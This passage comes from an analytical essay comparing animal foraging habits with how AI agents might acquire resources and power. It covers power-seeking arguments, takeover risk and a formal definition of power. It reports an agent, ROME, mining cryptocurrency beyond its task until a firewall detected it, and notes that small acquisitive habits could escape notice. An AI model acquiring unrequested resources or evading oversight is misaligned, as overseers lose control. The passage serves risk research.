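An agent may start with habits and acquire planning later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this can happen even under model-free training. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, and they expect it to plan because planning is more flexible than a set of habits tied to particular contexts. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied is good evidence that training can produce planning.

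How soon an agent starts to plan should depend on how much planning helps. Planning helps very little in a world with two identical patches and probably helps more where patches vary. It probably helps even more when engineers train one agent on many different tasks.

An agent could start planning its assigned task and still acquire resources by habit, so evidence that it plans in one area would not show that it plans in another.

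Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that agents limited to habits may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking, though researchers have yet to test this in complex environments. They list AI that follows habits without planning as one possible way to reduce the risk of a takeover without making AI easier to misuse. The animal cases suggest that such an agent might do nearly as well as a planner on a task with a flat optimum, but that it would also keep any acquisitive habits it had learned in training.

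Even an agent that plans may not pursue power. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claims that the agent would pursue power and that it would pursue enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

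His evidence about AI is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That shows the model could recognise the problem when he described it, but not how an agent would act in the middle of a long task. The idle forager in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation showed that an agent's words can be a poor guide to what it does next.

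Comparing AI agents with humans doesn't settle the question either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, while Thorstad thinks most would find the prospect unappealing. Neither paper offers data on this.

### What the cases support

The case for capable acquisition without a plan has several steps, and different evidence supports each one.

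| Step | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule can gather nearly as much as a planner | Woodpeckers, with over 94% of the maximum | One narrow task |
| Reward can produce such a rule | Neural networks with two patches | Engineers rewarded intake directly |
| A habit can meet needs the agent does not foresee | Inexperienced squirrels that remove acorn embryos | Winter comes every year |
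| Reward for a result can make the means attractive | Lind's simulated raven | Only a simulation, with a short chain of steps |
| An agent can acquire things its task does not require | ROME's cryptocurrency mining | No record of how much it earned or why it mined |
| The rule keeps working when conditions change | The 12-second clock, with 97–98% at two travel times | Young penguins that return to empty feeding grounds |

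The first two of the six steps have the best evidence, and no case covers all six. ROME is the only case in which an agent acquired something that nobody had rewarded it for acquiring, as far as its developers' account shows, and that account gives no amounts. An agent's habit could work well without gathering anything worrying, or it could be alarming but gather very little.

### Practice and feedback

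Foraging animals get a lot of practice and quick feedback. The rats in Kane's experiment visited scores of patches in each environment, and a starling learns within seconds whether another hop has produced food. An AI agent that negotiates a loan or buys a data centre may do so only once and wait months for the result. The foraging evidence therefore applies best to small, frequent acquisitions, such as restocking a machine or claiming unused processor time.

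Simulation can narrow this gap. Engineers can simulate the same vending business thousands of times and let an agent learn from every run, which no animal could do. But the agent may then learn habits that work because of errors in the simulation. Simulations are also more useful for predicting which drinks will sell than how a rival company or a government will respond to something it has never seen.

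### Stores that keep growing

Hunger and storage limit how much an animal can use. A starling can carry only so many worms, and stored acorns rot, sprout or disappear. If an animal adds $a$ items a day and loses a fraction $\delta$ of its store each day, the store levels off at

$$S = \frac{a}{\delta}.$$

A squirrel that buries 20 nuts a day and loses 5% of its store daily will never have more than 400. If it buries 3% fewer, the limit falls by 3%, to 388.

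Money and computing power can instead be used to acquire more of the same, so a flat optimum protects less against an imperfect rule. Suppose an agent and a planner start with equal resources, and the agent's rule achieves a share $s$ of the planner's growth rate. When the planner's resources have multiplied by $G$, the agent's have multiplied by $G^s$, so the agent has a fraction $G^{s-1}$ of what the planner has. The table applies this formula to four shares of maximum intake from the foraging cases, as if they were shares of the planner's growth rate.

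| Share of the best growth rate | Planner has grown 10-fold | Planner has grown 1,000-fold | Planner has grown 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (12-second clock) | 93% | 81% | 66% |
| 94% (woodpeckers) | 87% | 66% | 44% |
| 84% (people fishing, nearly even ponds) | 69% | 33% | 11% |
| 73% (people fishing, clumped ponds) | 54% | 15% | 2% |

A rule that looks nearly optimal over one season can therefore fall far behind if growth continues long enough, though real growth usually slows because markets fill up and equipment wears out. Even if the habit-driven agent falls behind, it can still end up with a lot. If it grows at 94% of the best rate, it will have grown about 660-fold by the time the planner has grown 1,000-fold.

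Without a natural limit, an agent might also keep acquiring money after it has enough. Some of Masumori and Ikegami's agents mostly stopped moving when they had plenty of energy. An agent with a habit of acquiring money would need a similar signal to stop, and training might not provide one. Scrub-jays keep caching food even when they never get to recover it, but they eventually run out of food to store.

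### Intake and control

Foraging theory measures how fast an animal gains something. Arguments about AI risk are often about power, which depends on what an agent could do next. Thorstad sets out the definition that Turner and colleagues used in 2021:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's situation and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in it. $V^*_R(s)$ is the greatest total reward the agent could get from there, with each step of delay multiplying later rewards by $\gamma$. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, is taken over many possible reward functions. Suppose the agent can move directly to any of $n$ final states, whose rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its power is then

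$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 0.5 with one option, 0.9 with nine, and 0.99 with 99. The formula does not include how much the agent has gathered so far. A woodpecker with a good intake rate may have no more options than a hungry one, so a high share of the maximum intake is weak evidence of power in this sense.

In this example, most of the benefit of extra options comes early. This fits Sharadin's argument that acquiring extreme amounts of power does not generally serve an agent's goals better than acquiring a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on the goal. An agent that wants to have fun tonight soon has enough power, while one that wants to maximise pleasure, with no limit in time or space, could always use more. Most foraging rules serve goals closer to the first kind, since hunger eventually fades.

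*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they offer, so knowing that it tends to seek power helps little in predicting its choice. It helps more when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, an option none of the foraging animals had.

Gaining control over people also differs from gathering food because people can resist. A patch runs down in much the same way whatever rule the forager uses, but people who notice an agent's habit can change their passwords, block its payments or remove the cue it relies on. An agent that plans and understands their response may find a way around it, while one that acts on habit will often carry on as before. This is the best reason to think that planning matters more for gaining power than for gathering resources. The difference is one of degree, though, because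 squirrels and jays also face thieves.

### Time and breadth of training

Evolution had far longer to tune foraging rules than engineers have had to train agents. Animals used those rules in real habitats, where a rule that failed in a bad winter could disappear. An AI agent's habits may come from a few months of training, much of it in simulated tasks, so they have had fewer chances to fail before deployment. Competition could continue the tuning after deployment. If companies copy the agents that earn the most and drop the others, profitable habits will spread even if no agent plans ahead.

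An AI agent's training can also cover a much wider range of situations than a wasp's ancestors faced. A language model learns from text about trade, law, programming and fraud, and may have a workable habit for each. This range gives the agent more ways to acquire resources, but also more chances to apply a habit where it doesn't work.

Engineers can correct a bad habit faster than natural selection can, if they notice it. The young penguins' preference for cool, productive water may take generations to change, whereas a company can retrain its agent in weeks. A firewall detected ROME's mining, but a habit that earned a little money through ordinary purchases might go unnoticed.
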